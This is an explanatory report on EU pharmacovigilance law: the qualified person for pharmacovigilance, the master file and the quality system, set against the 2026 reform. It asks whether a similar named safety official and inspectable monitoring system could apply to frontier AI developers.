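# Qualified persons for pharmacovigilance, inspectable safety systems, and their use for AI developers

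## How medicines are monitored after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, and most of it happens after a medicine has gone on sale. In the European Union (EU), the member states' national authorities, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) license medicines and supervise them afterwards. The EMA coordinates the work. The law also places duties directly on the marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell a medicine. The holder must keep a named "qualified person" responsible for its safety monitoring, describe the monitoring system in a master file, and let inspectors examine the whole arrangement.

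According to *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), which EMA issues jointly with the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), a network of national regulators, EU law is meant to prevent harm from adverse reactions and to give patients, professionals and the public timely safety information. This includes harm from taking a medicine in a way its licence does not cover and from being exposed to it at work, so a company cannot dismiss a report because the patient ignored the leaflet.

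### What trials miss

Companies test medicines in trials before regulators approve them, so it is fair to ask why anyone needs a second system. Much of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a company has tried a new medicine on 3,000 people, and suppose the medicine causes liver failure in one user in 10,000. Each participant has a 0.9999 chance of escaping. The chance that at least one of them does not is

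$$1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.26$$

So a trial of this size would produce no cases about three times in four. A single case would prove little, because liver failure has other causes and the investigators could reasonably blame one of them. The chance of two or more cases, which might look like a pattern, is under 4%. The company would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Once a million people have taken the medicine, though, the expected number of cases is 100.

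A trial can miss delayed harms however many people it enrols. Investigators who follow people for twelve months cannot detect damage that takes three years to appear.

Interactions between medicines are even harder to detect, because a trial can reveal them only in participants who take both medicines. Trials often exclude people with other illnesses, who are the most likely to take several drugs. If only 60 of the 3,000 participants take a particular second medicine, and the combination injures one person in 200, the chance of seeing a case is again about 26%. The trial would probably miss the reaction even though it is common among people who take both medicines.

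Monitoring medicines after they go on sale covers a larger and more varied population than trials do, but the evidence is weaker. Patients are not randomly assigned to treatment, and there is no comparison group. Because many reactions go unreported and each report records only a suspected reaction, the number of reports does not show how often a medicine causes harm.

### From one patient to a regulator's decision

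Suppose a woman starts a new tablet for high blood pressure and develops jaundice six weeks later. Her doctor or pharmacist can report it, or she can report it herself, which EU legislation has supported in every member state since 2012. The report can go to the national authority or to the company, and in this example it goes to the company.

Staff there first check that they have a valid case report, a report of a suspected adverse reaction in one patient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) requires an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected reaction and the medicine concerned. The woman's account includes all four, whereas "Someone told me these tablets are bad for the liver" lacks most of them. The staff enter her account in the company's safety database, assess it, and code the jaundice using MedDRA, a standard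 international dictionary of medical terms, so that "went yellow" and "jaundice" are recorded under the same term.

The company then sends the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's central database of suspected adverse reactions, which EMA runs. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the company has 15 days after learning of a serious case to report it, and 90 days for a non-serious case that occurred in the EU. Since December 2025, EMA has automatically notified every organisation that files reports of how well it is meeting the deadlines.

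The woman's report joins millions of others in the database. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) puts the total at over 31.2 million reports, relating to nearly 17.9 million separate cases. One case can generate several reports because follow-up information arrives as a new report. In 2025, the database received nearly 1.8 million reports of reactions to medicines already on sale.

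A single case of jaundice rarely leads a regulator to act. Regulators look for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm that deserves investigation. EMA's team screens for signals on medicines with a single EU-wide licence. For medicines with national licences, the member states divide the work. Lead countries cover 1,695 active substances, and each national authority covers whatever else it has licensed.

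Companies must also look for signals. From February 2018, under a pilot scheme, companies monitored EudraVigilance only for selected substances. The 2025 regulation ended the pilot, and every marketing authorisation holder must now monitor the data available to it in EudraVigilance alongside its other sources. The regulation also removed the duty to notify regulators separately of each signal a company has validated. Companies can still report signals through other channels, such as the periodic safety reports they file on each medicine and applications to change a product's licence.

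If EMA's screening finds several more cases of jaundice with the same tablet, its staff review the evidence and validate the signal when the evidence justifies further analysis. If a validated signal needs more analysis, a regulator must confirm it within 30 days of receiving it. In practice, that regulator is a rapporteur (the committee member assigned to the medicine) or the lead member state. If they decline to confirm it, the regulation calls for special attention to the unconfirmed signal when new signals about the same medicine follow.

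A confirmed signal goes to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), EMA's expert committee on medicine safety, whose members include representatives of patients and health professionals. PRAC can ask the company for every liver case it holds. It can then recommend a new warning, regular liver tests, limits on who may take the tablet or, in the most extreme case, suspension of the licence. The European Commission decides whether to act on the recommendation for medicines with an EU-wide licence, and national authorities decide for the rest. Regulators can also require the company to run and pay for a safety study. For the blood-pressure tablet, the likely outcome is a new line in the leaflet and a letter to doctors.

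Few potential signals reach PRAC. EMA reports that its team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA had validated 33 and the member states 27. About 85% of the 60 drew on EudraVigilance data. A screen for rare harms has to produce many false alarms, so the low yield is not in itself a fault. But these figures don't measure how many real harms the screening missed.

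They also give no information about reports that never arrived. Regulators can analyse only what is in the database or in other sources open to them. In this example, the company's staff first decided whether the woman's complaint was a suspected reaction, whether it was serious and how to code it. If a call-centre worker had filed it as a complaint about packaging, it would not have appeared in EudraVigilance. EMA's new notices can flag late reports but not missing ones. This is much of the reason why European rules govern how a company organises its monitoring, instead of only requiring it to send in reports.

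### The layers of law

Those rules sit in four layers, from general duties down to practical guidance.

Directive 2001/83/EC is the EU's general code on medicines for human use. Most of its pharmacovigilance provisions are in Title IX. As a directive, it binds member states, which must write its requirements into their own law.

Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 needs no national law to take effect. It governs EMA and the central route to market, in which a company applies once for a single licence valid across the EU. Chapter 3 contains its pharmacovigilance provisions. Legislators overhauled the safety parts of both acts in 2010 after a major Commission review, and the amended rules have applied since July 2012.

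Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012 ranks below these and turns general duties into specific ones. It covers what goes in the master file, how a company audits its own system, how companies and regulators monitor EudraVigilance, and what a case report must contain. The 2025 regulation, which supplied the four-part test for the woman's report, amends it. Its changes to companies' signal duties took effect in August 2025, and the rest took effect on 12 February 2026.

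Several of those later changes concern outsourcing, which is common in this field. When a company hands safety work to a contractor, their contract must now state who does what, how the two will exchange safety data, and that the contractor accepts audits and inspections. Regulators may inspect the contractor even if the contract omits this agreement, because defects in a contract should not hinder an inspection, as the European Commission explains in the preamble.

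The last layer is the guidance mentioned above, good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP). EMA writes it with national authorities under a mandate in the Directive. Each module covers one process, such as handling case reports or managing signals. GVP is not legislation, but it uses "shall" for legal duties and "should" for advice on how to meet them. It applies to companies and regulators, and to medicines with national or EU-wide licences.

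Guidance is also the easiest layer to change. EMA and HMA have revised modules repeatedly since the first set came into force in July 2012, usually after public consultation. EMA planned to update the signal module during 2026 to match the amended regulation. *Euro Roundup*, a news column from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that the inspection guidance has already changed to reflect the new rules on subcontractors.

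### The 2026 reform

The top two layers are about to change. On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to their replacements, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. The EU's Official Journal published them on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026), from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre, gives the Directive's Official Journal reference as L 2026/2649 and confirms that it repeals Directive 2001/83/EC.

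The new acts enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions will not apply until later. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026) lists the parts that apply at once: measures on medicine shortages, a reward for developing new antimicrobials, supervised test environments for novel products and EMA's international cooperation. Pharmacovigilance is not among them, so for roughly two more years the 2001 Directive, the 2004 Regulation and the implementing regulation under them will continue to govern how companies monitor their medicines.

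*EU Pharma Package* (2026), by the law firm Bird & Bird, analyses the transitional rules for the EU's new medicines laws, using the compromise texts that the Council published in March. On the firm's reading, medicines already on the market get no general exemption, and the new Directive's continuing duties, including pharmacovigilance, will cover a company's whole portfolio from the date of application. EU-level safety reviews still open on that date will finish under the old Directive, but open procedures that impose safety studies on centrally licensed medicines will move to the new Regulation. The compromise texts preceded formal adoption, so details may differ in the published acts.

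The institutions look more stable than the legislation. Europa Press reports that PRAC will be one of only two EMA committees for human medicines to remain after the reform. Much of the practical detail is still undecided, because the Commission has to write implementing acts, regulators have to revise guidance, and member states have until December 2028 to put the new Directive into national law.

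### The question for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem. They test a model before release, but some of its failures are discovered only when large numbers of people use it. Would oversight after release improve if each developer had to designate a safety official, a named person responsible for monitoring and answerable to a regulator, and run a monitoring system that the regulator could inspect? The medicines model has three relevant parts: the person responsible for the system, the file that describes it, and the inspection that compares the description with what the company does. Each could fail without the others, and it is not obvious that all three would work equally well for AI.

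## The qualified person: appointment, duties and power

The named individual is called the "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", which the industry shortens to QPPV. Under Article 104 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), as amended in 2010, this person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for establishing and maintaining the company's pharmacovigilance system. The company must give the authorities the person's name and contact details. Most of the other detail about the role is in Article 10 of Implementing Regulation 520/2012 and in Module I of GVP.

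### A role that began in 1993

The QPPV role dates from 1993, though some reference works date it to 2004. WordDisk's *Qualified Person Responsible For Pharmacovigilance*, a copy of a Wikipedia entry, for example, traces it to Article 23 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004.

*Council Directive 93/39/EEC*, adopted on 14 June 1993, added a pharmacovigilance chapter to an earlier medicines directive. The new Article 29c required each company to have an "appropriately qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" at its disposal "permanently and continuously". Member states had to comply before 1 January 1995. Five weeks after adopting the directive, the Council adopted Regulation (EEC) No 2309/93, which set up the EU-wide licensing route and the agency now called EMA. Article 21 of that Regulation placed the same duty to have a qualified person on companies with an EU-wide licence.

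The 1993 laws gave the qualified person a fairly narrow job. The person had to run a system that collected, at a single point in the Community, information about every suspected adverse reaction known to the company's staff and sales representatives. They also had to prepare reports for regulators and make sure regulators got full and prompt answers to their questions, including questions about how much of the medicine the company had sold.

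Neither 1993 law specified where the qualified person had to live. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) kept the role for centrally licensed medicines and required the person to reside in the Community. Legislators added the same condition to the Directive for other medicines the same year.

The 2010 reform made a larger change by replacing the list of tasks with responsibility for the whole pharmacovigilance system. Other departments and outside firms do some of the work in a company's system, so the QPPV became responsible for the work of many people who might not report to them.

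Directive (EU) 2026/2649 will replace these provisions in December 2028. The Commission's 2023 proposal for that Directive kept the main requirements that the qualified person be permanently available, reside in the Union, and be responsible for establishing and maintaining the system. The Commission could still change the detailed rules when it writes the new implementing acts.

### Who can hold the post

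EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012), the consultation draft of Module I, sets out how regulators expected companies to apply the 2010 reform. Most of its text on the QPPV appears in the final module. According to a presentation by EMA staff member Priya Bahri, the agency planned to release a revised Module I in the second quarter of 2026 to reflect the amended legislation.

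The QPPV must be a natural person, so a company cannot name a department or a consultancy. The QPPV must also reside and operate in the EU or in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which means an American manufacturer cannot appoint its head of safety in New Jersey. The residence rule probably exists so that European regulators can easily reach the person.

The QPPV can take holidays despite the requirement to be permanently available. EMA expects companies to arrange a back-up whom regulators can reach through the QPPV's usual contact details, and expects the QPPV to give that person the information they need. The back-up covers absences but does not share the post, because each pharmacovigilance system can have only one QPPV.

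Under Article 10, the company must ensure that the QPPV has adequate theoretical and practical knowledge, but the law sets no examination and requires no particular degree. A QPPV who lacks basic medical training must have the help of someone who has it, and the company must document this arrangement. In its draft, EMA also asks for skill in managing pharmacovigilance systems, and for expertise, or access to expertise, in fields such as epidemiology and biostatistics.

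The company decides whether a candidate meets the standard. EMA expects it to review the person's university qualifications, experience and knowledge of EU requirements before the appointment, and then to train them in its own system. Regulators learn who the QPPV is, but no rule requires them to approve the choice first. They can question it later, for instance during an inspection.

The authorities need current contact details for the qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV). In 2012, companies reported a change of QPPV through the procedure for varying a medicine's licence. The trade notice *Is an Update of the QPPV´s Contact Details a Variation?* explains that companies now enter new contact details in the Article 57 database, EMA's register of authorised medicines, without varying the licence.

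National authorities can also ask for a local contact person who reports to the QPPV on pharmacovigilance. The QPPV need not be this person's line manager. The Czech Republic requires a local contact from every marketing authorisation holder, even one that does not sell its medicine there. The Danish regulator has the legal power to ask for one but had not done so by May 2024.

### What the QPPV must do

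The duties in EMA's draft vary in strength. For reporting, the QPPV must ensure that the company files its safety documents as the law requires, that the data it sends to regulators are correct and complete, and that regulators' requests are answered fully and promptly. The QPPV is also the regulators' single contact point, 24 hours a day, and their contact for inspections.

The wording is weaker for decisions about the medicine itself. The QPPV should have an overview of each product's safety profile and be aware of its licence conditions. They should provide "input" into risk management plans, which describe how a company will investigate and reduce a medicine's risks, and into the preparation of regulatory action, such as a new warning or an urgent restriction on use. Their role is somewhat firmer in safety studies after approval, where they take part in reviewing and signing off the protocols.

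The QPPV is expected to make sure that evidence of harm is properly organized and reaches the right people. Others make most of the decisions about what the company then does with the medicine.

The QPPV oversees written procedures, contracts, staff training, audit reports and the safety database. They should know, for example, whether the database failed any of its validation tests and how the company responded. In a company with hundreds of products, one person cannot read every case report. The QPPV may therefore delegate tasks to qualified staff, such as a safety expert for a particular medicine. The delegation should be on record, and the QPPV must keep an overview of all the products.

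### The authority the company must provide

The QPPV could easily become a figurehead, so Article 10 requires the company to give them "sufficient authority to influence" its pharmacovigilance activities and its quality system (the procedures, training, records and audits it uses to check its own monitoring). The company must also define the QPPV's duties in a job description and show the QPPV's position on an organisational chart.

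EU guidance from before the 2012 regulation, known as Volume 9A, already directed companies to give the QPPV adequate resources, access to relevant information and sufficient authority, according to training slides from the Drug Information Association, a professional body. The regulation made the authority requirement legally binding.

EMA's draft partly explains what "influence" means in practice. The QPPV should have authority over the master file and receive notice of any change to it. They should be able to change the pharmacovigilance system and trigger an audit. They should have access to all information they themselves consider relevant. Otherwise, a manager could withhold a worrying trial result by deciding that the QPPV did not need it.

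The draft also covers acquisitions. Suppose a company is buying a medicine that has been on sale for 20 years. If the company's lawyers complete the purchase without securing the old case reports, its safety staff may not be able to tell whether a new report fits an established pattern. EMA therefore expects the company to tell the QPPV early in due diligence, show the QPPV the contract terms on safety data, and give the QPPV the authority to request changes to them.

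Most of these specific powers are ones a company "should" provide, so they are only advice, whereas the general requirement for sufficient authority is binding. A company could deny its QPPV the power to trigger audits and argue that the person still had sufficient authority, but it would have to defend that position to an inspector.

Article 104 and Article 10 also do not require the QPPV to sit on the board or report to the chief executive. They give the QPPV no special protection from dismissal, and the company can replace the QPPV without a regulator's consent. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives general protection to workers who report breaches of EU medicines law.

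### One week in the role

An invented example shows how these powers work together. Marta is the QPPV of a mid-sized company that sells the blood-pressure tablet from the previous section. The company usually receives one or two reports per month of liver injury for the tablet.

On Monday, Marta learns that six reports have arrived in a week. If reports arrived independently at an average of 1.5 a month, six or more would arrive in a given week only about twice in a million weeks. But reports are not always independent. A newspaper story might have prompted people to report old cases, or a hospital might have sent several at once. Marta asks a safety physician to review all six and tells staff to contact the reporting doctors about test results, alcohol use and other medicines. She can order this work herself because it is part of running the monitoring system.

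On Wednesday, she finds that three of the six reports reached the company's contractor nine days before anyone forwarded them. The 15-day deadline for serious cases runs from the day the contractor received a valid report. At least 11 of those days have passed, so she has at most four left to submit them. She checks the contractor's figures for last month and finds that it sent 14 of its 80 serious cases late, an on-time rate of 82.5%.

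Marta moves the three cases to her own staff. She changes the procedure so that the contractor must forward every suspected liver injury within one day, and she triggers an audit. If the company has given her the authority that EMA describes, she can do all of this without asking anyone to approve it as a business decision. She probably can't hire four more people or end the contract, only recommend it, because under GVP managers are responsible for providing adequate resources. If they refuse, she should put her concerns in writing so that an inspector can see the company knew about the problem.

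At seven on Friday evening, a national regulator asks how many liver cases the company holds and how many people take the tablet. Marta must be able to get data from the safety database at any hour, so the company has a database specialist on call. The head of marketing would rather wait until Monday and send the figures with an explanation. Marta is responsible for a full and prompt response, so she replies that night. She also tells the regulator that the total may be incomplete because the contractor has been sending cases late.

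By then, Marta thinks the leaflet needs a warning about liver injury. She has much less control over this decision. She can argue for the change and help prepare the application, but senior management decides whether to propose it. She also cannot stop sales of the tablet.

But she can take her concerns outside the company. The QPPV's duties in EMA's draft include giving the authorities any other information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks. Marta could therefore send the regulator the six cases and her physician's assessment even if her managers did not want a new warning. The regulator could then begin a review and, if the evidence supported it, require the warning. This is probably her strongest power over the product, but using it might damage her relationship with the people who decide her pay and promotion.

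### What "personally accountable" means

The Directive makes the QPPV responsible for establishing and maintaining the pharmacovigilance system. A medicine can injure people even when its maker's monitoring system works perfectly, and the QPPV would not then have breached this duty. The entry that WordDisk copied therefore overstates the duty when it describes the QPPV as "personally responsible for the safety of" the company's products.

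The company also has its own responsibility. It may delegate any pharmacovigilance task, including the QPPV role, but ultimate responsibility for the tasks and for the quality of the system "always remains with the marketing authorisation holder", according to EMA's draft. The company cannot defend itself against a regulator by blaming its QPPV for everything.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/84/EU* (2010) calls on member states, where appropriate, to ensure that a marketing authorisation holder that fails to comply faces effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties. It provides no matching penalty for the QPPV.

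National law can go further, because member states write their own rules on offences and decide when an employee is liable for a company's breach. Ordinary criminal law also applies to QPPVs, so one who forged safety records could be prosecuted.

There appears to be no published case of a European authority penalising a QPPV personally for running a poor monitoring system. One of the best-known European prosecutions over a medicine's safety concerned Mediator, a French diabetes drug that damaged some patients' heart valves. In 2021, a Paris court convicted its manufacturer, Servier, of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter. It also convicted the company's former second-in-command, who received a suspended prison sentence. The case shows that individuals can be punished over a medicine's harms, but the charges came from general criminal law and the individual was a senior executive.

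In practice, a QPPV is accountable mainly in the sense that regulators know whom to ask for an explanation. The QPPV may also lose their job or reputation if the system fails. These consequences may be enough to make someone careful, but they are different from legal liability, and it would be misleading to cite the QPPV as a proven example of punishing individuals for corporate safety failures.

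### A stronger role in the factory

European medicines law gives firmer legal powers to another named person, the batch-release qualified person, a role that existed before the QPPV. Article 48 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every holder of a manufacturing authorisation to have at least one qualified person at its disposal "permanently and continuously". The QPPV rules share this wording, which suggests that legislators in 1993 used the earlier role as a model.

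The batch-release qualified person certifies that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch according to the law and the terms of the product's licence. The company cannot release the batch for sale without that certification. The table compares the two roles.

| | QPPV | Batch-release qualified person |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | The marketing authorisation holder | The holder of a manufacturing authorisation |
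| How many | One for each pharmacovigilance system | At least one for each holder |
| Entry standard | Adequate knowledge, which the company assesses | Degree-level study and practical experience that the Directive specifies |
| Main power | Influence over the monitoring system and direct contact with regulators | Refusal to certify a batch |
| Action against the individual | No specific sanction in EU pharmacovigilance law | A member state may provide for temporary suspension during proceedings for failing to meet obligations |

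The March 2026 compromise text of the new Directive keeps the batch-release role in Articles 151 to 154, including certification of each batch and the possibility of suspension.

Certification gives this person a simple source of power. A production manager can't ship a doubtful batch without the person's signature, which the person can withhold without persuading the board. The personal risk is also clearer, because an authority can ask why they signed a particular certificate.

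It would be hard to give the QPPV the same kind of veto. A batch-release decision mostly concerns whether a particular batch meets a specification. The QPPV's work is continuous, and most of the important decisions require judging uncertain evidence. If six people develop liver injury, someone has to weigh that against the strokes and heart attacks that the tablet prevents. European law leaves the final decision to regulators, who can consider data from other companies and consult PRAC. A QPPV with power to withdraw a medicine might act faster, but might also deprive patients of a useful treatment on weak evidence.

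A QPPV could certify narrower steps. For example, the law could require the QPPV's signature before a company closes a serious safety investigation. EU law currently has no general requirement of this kind.

### Outsourced and national versions

A small company with one product and few reports might not need a full-time QPPV. EU rules allow it to give the role to an outside person or organisation, as long as a named individual serves as QPPV. The same individual may serve several companies if they can meet all their obligations to each.

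Using an outside QPPV gives small companies access to someone with more experience than they could afford to employ, but it makes the requirement for sufficient authority harder to satisfy. The QPPV may not hear about a complaint at a sales meeting, and may hesitate to criticise a client who can end the contract. If five clients have urgent problems in the same week, the QPPV must respond to all five. EMA sets no maximum number of clients, and the workload is acceptable as long as the QPPV can do the job.

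The contract and inspection rules for outsourced safety work, described in the previous section, reduce some of these problems. EMA's draft also recommends that the company regularly audit the outside firm or check its work in other ways.

Germany has its own version of the role, the *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, named after the *Stufenplan*, a graduated plan for how German authorities respond to risks from medicines. Section 63a of the Medicines Act requires a company that markets finished medicines to appoint a suitably expert and reliable person who resides in an EU member state. That person sets up and runs the pharmacovigilance system, collects and assesses reports of risks, and coordinates the necessary measures.

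The German law also makes the *Stufenplanbeauftragter* responsible for meeting legal duties to notify the authorities about medicine risks. This ties the individual to particular obligations more closely than the general wording of Article 104 does. The Act allows the same person to serve as the batch-release qualified person, which could suit a small manufacturer but makes one person responsible for two important checks.

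The United Kingdom kept the role after leaving the EU. *Pharmacovigilance requirements*, guidance for companies that hold UK licences (last updated in January 2025), cites regulation 182 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 as the legal basis. Depending on the category of medicine, UK law either still applies Article 10 of the EU regulation or mirrors it, so the duties are very similar.

The UK and EU have different residence rules. A QPPV for UK medicines may live and work in the UK, the EU or elsewhere in the European Economic Area. A company could therefore appoint someone in Dublin to cover both markets, but someone in London could cover only the UK. If the QPPV is based outside the UK, the company must also appoint a contact person who lives and works in the UK. This person needs access to the adverse reaction reports and the master file, and must be able to help answer questions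 from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

Companies must submit changes to the UK QPPV's details within 14 days. The contact person does not need a deputy, but if they will be away for more than a month, the company must assign someone else and tell the MHRA within 14 days. Applicants for a UK licence must prove that they have a QPPV and sign a statement that they have the means to fulfil their pharmacovigilance duties.

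### Responsibility without power

The rules can be criticized for making the QPPV responsible for a system that the QPPV does not control. The QPPV answers to regulators for the work of contractors, database specialists and safety staff, while senior managers control the budget and can replace the QPPV. If the system fails, those managers may try to avoid blame by saying that safety was the QPPV's job.

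The best reply is that the company has a legal duty to give the QPPV this authority. A QPPV who cannot get access to data or correct a faulty procedure has evidence that the company is breaching Article 10. Inspectors can check for such a breach in the job description, the organisational chart and the audit records. The company also remains ultimately responsible, so leaving the QPPV powerless does not protect it from enforcement.

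This reply works fairly well for the monitoring system, because an inspector can ask whether the QPPV received the contractor's late-reporting figures, whether the QPPV requested an audit and what managers did next. It works less well for decisions about money and products. "Sufficient authority to influence" does not entitle the QPPV to a larger staff or a new warning in the leaflet, and a company can consider their advice and still reject it.

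The QPPV's direct access to regulators partly fills that gap. But this depends on the QPPV being willing to go to the regulator against the employer's wishes, and on the regulator acting on the report. A company that wanted a QPPV who wouldn't raise concerns could choose someone inexperienced or financially dependent on the post, and the rules on appointment might not prevent it.

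## The master file and the quality system it describes

An inspector who doubts that Marta has enough authority can start checking her company's assurances against its pharmacovigilance system master file (PSMF). In this file, a company describes how it monitors the safety of its medicines, who does the work and how well they have done it recently. Companies applying for new EU licences have had to keep one since July 2012, and holders of older licences had until 2015 to comply.

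### Why one file replaced many copies

According to Hall in *PIPA Pharmacovigilance System Master File Working Group*, companies used to submit a description of their monitoring system with each new licence application, and regulators asked for a separate summary when they inspected. Hall chairs a master file group at PIPA, a UK association for people who work in medicine safety and medical information.

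Those descriptions went out of date. A company that won ten licences in ten years would have filed ten descriptions. If it replaced its safety database in the sixth year, the first five would describe a database it no longer used.

The master file is a single document that the company keeps and updates itself. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module II* (2012), the consultation draft of the guidance on the file, explains that the company can change the contents without applying to vary any of its licences. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) sets out the minimum contents. In the preamble, the Commission expects the file to help companies plan audits, help QPPVs supervise the system, and let national authorities check compliance.

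A licence application now includes only a short summary of the system. Like a UK application, the summary contains proof that the applicant has a QPPV and a signed statement of means. It also gives the QPPV's contact details, the member states where they live and work, and the address where the applicant keeps the master file. A regulator can ask for the full file while assessing the application but doesn't have to, so a medicine can reach the market before any regulator has read the current version. Makers of traditional herbal medicines don't have to submit the summary, but they must still keep a file.

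Each file covers one pharmacovigilance system, not necessarily one company. A large manufacturer might run separate systems for vaccines and for cough remedies, with a file for each. Several companies can also share a system. Every medicine a company has licensed in the EU must be covered by a file.

### What the file contains

The Regulation requires the file to be accurate and to "reflect the pharmacovigilance system in place". EMA's guidance divides the contents into seven sections, followed by annexes for lists and figures that change often. Pharma Deutschland's *Pharmacovigilance System Master File (PSMF)*, a template from a German trade association, follows the same order and is more than 60 pages long when blank.

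| Subject | Main text | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified person | Responsibilities, authority and back-up arrangements | A: CV, job description, list of delegated tasks |
| Organisation | Departments, sites and contractors, and how they relate | B: names, addresses and contracts |
| Data sources | How case reports arrive and who collects them | C: collection sites, studies and patient support programmes |
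| Computer systems | What each system does, who runs it and whether it is fit for purpose | D: supporting details |
| Processes | How staff handle cases, assess risks and update leaflets | E: list of written procedures |
| Performance | How the company measures its own work | F: measures and results |
| Quality system | Records, training and audits | G: completed and scheduled audits |
| Products | | H: each medicine, its active substance and the countries that have licensed it |
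| Change log | | I: dated changes to the main text |

The section on the qualified person must show that the QPPV has sufficient authority over the system, so Marta's company would have to explain there how she can trigger an audit or get data at night. The file also lists the tasks she has delegated, so an inspector can question both the person who does the work and the person responsible for it.

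The section on data sources has to cover the whole world, because European regulators also need cases from elsewhere, such as a patient in Brazil reporting a reaction to a tablet that the company also sells in Belgium. In its 2012 draft, the European Medicines Agency asked companies to list every study, patient registry and support programme that might generate case reports, including those completed in the previous two years. An inspector can then pick a programme from the list and ask what happened to its reports.

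For computer systems, the company describes where each database is, what it does, who operates it, and whether tests have shown that it works as intended. The section on processes includes an explanation of how the company decides what to do when evidence of a risk emerges. It needs enough detail for an inspector to follow a report from the first telephone call to a decision about the leaflet, so a list of procedure titles isn't enough.

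The change log, which the Regulation calls a logbook, covers the last five years. Each entry gives the date, the person responsible for the change and, where appropriate, the reason. The log doesn't have to include changes to the contents of the annexes or to the QPPV's CV and contact details, but EMA expects a separate history of changes to the annexes. The company must also tell EMA immediately if it changes its QPPV or moves the file. With both records, an inspector in 2026 can work out what the system looked like when a report went missing in 2024.

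EMA wants companies to notify the QPPV promptly of new corrective actions, changes to the safety database and major new contracts. The QPPV should also accept in writing any new product added to the system and any transfer of responsibility for the system. This at least prevents a company from buying a portfolio of medicines and making someone responsible for it without their knowledge.

### Where it is kept and how fast it must arrive

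Companies must keep the file in the EU, either at the site where they do most of their pharmacovigilance or the one where the QPPV works. If they do most of that work outside the EU, the QPPV's site is the default. EMA wants a physical office address even for an electronic file.

The QPPV must have permanent access to the master file. The file must also be "permanently and immediately available for inspection" at its registered site, so an inspector who arrives there does not have to wait for head office to send it. An electronic file satisfies this rule if staff at the site can open it directly and print a clearly arranged copy.

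National authorities can also request a copy remotely, which the company must deliver within seven days at its own expense (Kulkarni 2014, *Responding to concerns over the PSMF*). An authority may ask for only part of the file, and may ask for the change log at regular intervals.

Companies should have to maintain the file continuously because a week is long enough to collect and check documents but probably too short to invent a convincing history of audits, training and late reports. A company that had neglected the file for two years could still correct the grammar and update the organisational chart, but it would struggle to fix the dates on the underlying records honestly.

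A company must keep the elements that the master file describes for at least five years after formally ending the system. It must keep safety data and documents about each medicine for as long as the licence lasts and for at least ten years afterwards.

### The quality system behind the file

The master file must also describe the company's quality system. The European Commission breaks this system into planning the work, following the plan, checking whether the work was done properly, and improving it where necessary. National authorities and EMA must run their own quality systems.

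The quality system starts with written procedures, which must cover, among other things, continuous monitoring of safety data, scientific evaluation of risks, accurate reporting to EudraVigilance, and changes to product information. A useful procedure for a call centre would set out what counts as a suspected reaction, what to ask the caller, where to enter the answers and when to send them on. It would also cover what to do when the computer system is down, because the Regulation requires instructions for urgent situations and for keeping the work going.

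Everyone who does pharmacovigilance work must receive initial and continuing training, and the company must keep records of it. EMA extends the training requirement to anyone who may receive a safety report. A sales representative who hears about a case of jaundice over lunch with a doctor therefore needs to know how to report it.

Record-keeping rules cover decisions as well as data. The company must be able to trace what it did to investigate a safety concern, how long the investigation took, what it decided and how it reached the decision. If managers rejected Marta's proposed warning about liver injury, an inspector should be able to find out when and why.

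#### Measuring performance

Performance indicators are optional under the Regulation, and a company must list them in the annex only if it uses them. But the file must describe how the company monitors its performance, and EMA's guidance calls for figures on the punctuality of 15-day and 90-day reports over the past year. In practice, a company without indicators would struggle to satisfy an inspector.

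A company can work out the same on-time rate for all its serious cases that Marta worked out for her contractor. Suppose it had to report 1,200 in a year and sent 1,176 of them within 15 days:

$$\text{on-time rate} = \frac{1176}{1200} = 98\%$$

If the company's target is 97%, it has met the target. The 24 late cases might be spread across the year and due to the occasional holiday or illness, or they might have come from one contractor in one month. The annual rate is the same either way, so a company that reports nothing else can miss a serious failure.

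The rate also leaves out every case that never reached the safety database. Losing a report therefore lowers a company's rate less than sending it a day late, because a lost report is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Companies can reduce this problem with reconciliation, in which staff compare the number of possible reactions a source recorded with the number that reached the database.

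Under EMA's draft, companies should look beyond case reports and measure the quality of what they submit, whether their periodic safety reports and safety-related licence changes are on time, and whether they have kept the commitments in their risk management plans. For licence changes, according to Kulkarni, inspectors have asked for a series of dates, from the day the company decided a change was necessary to the day the new leaflet went into the packs. This is one of the more useful measures because it tracks the warning all the way to the patient. It would reveal the delay at a company that submits every application on time but takes eight months to print the leaflet.

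#### Audits and corrective action

Companies must audit the quality system at regular intervals, using people who are not directly involved in or responsible for the work under review. The auditors can be company employees. An auditor from another department is independent of the case-processing team but has the same employer and possibly the same chief executive.

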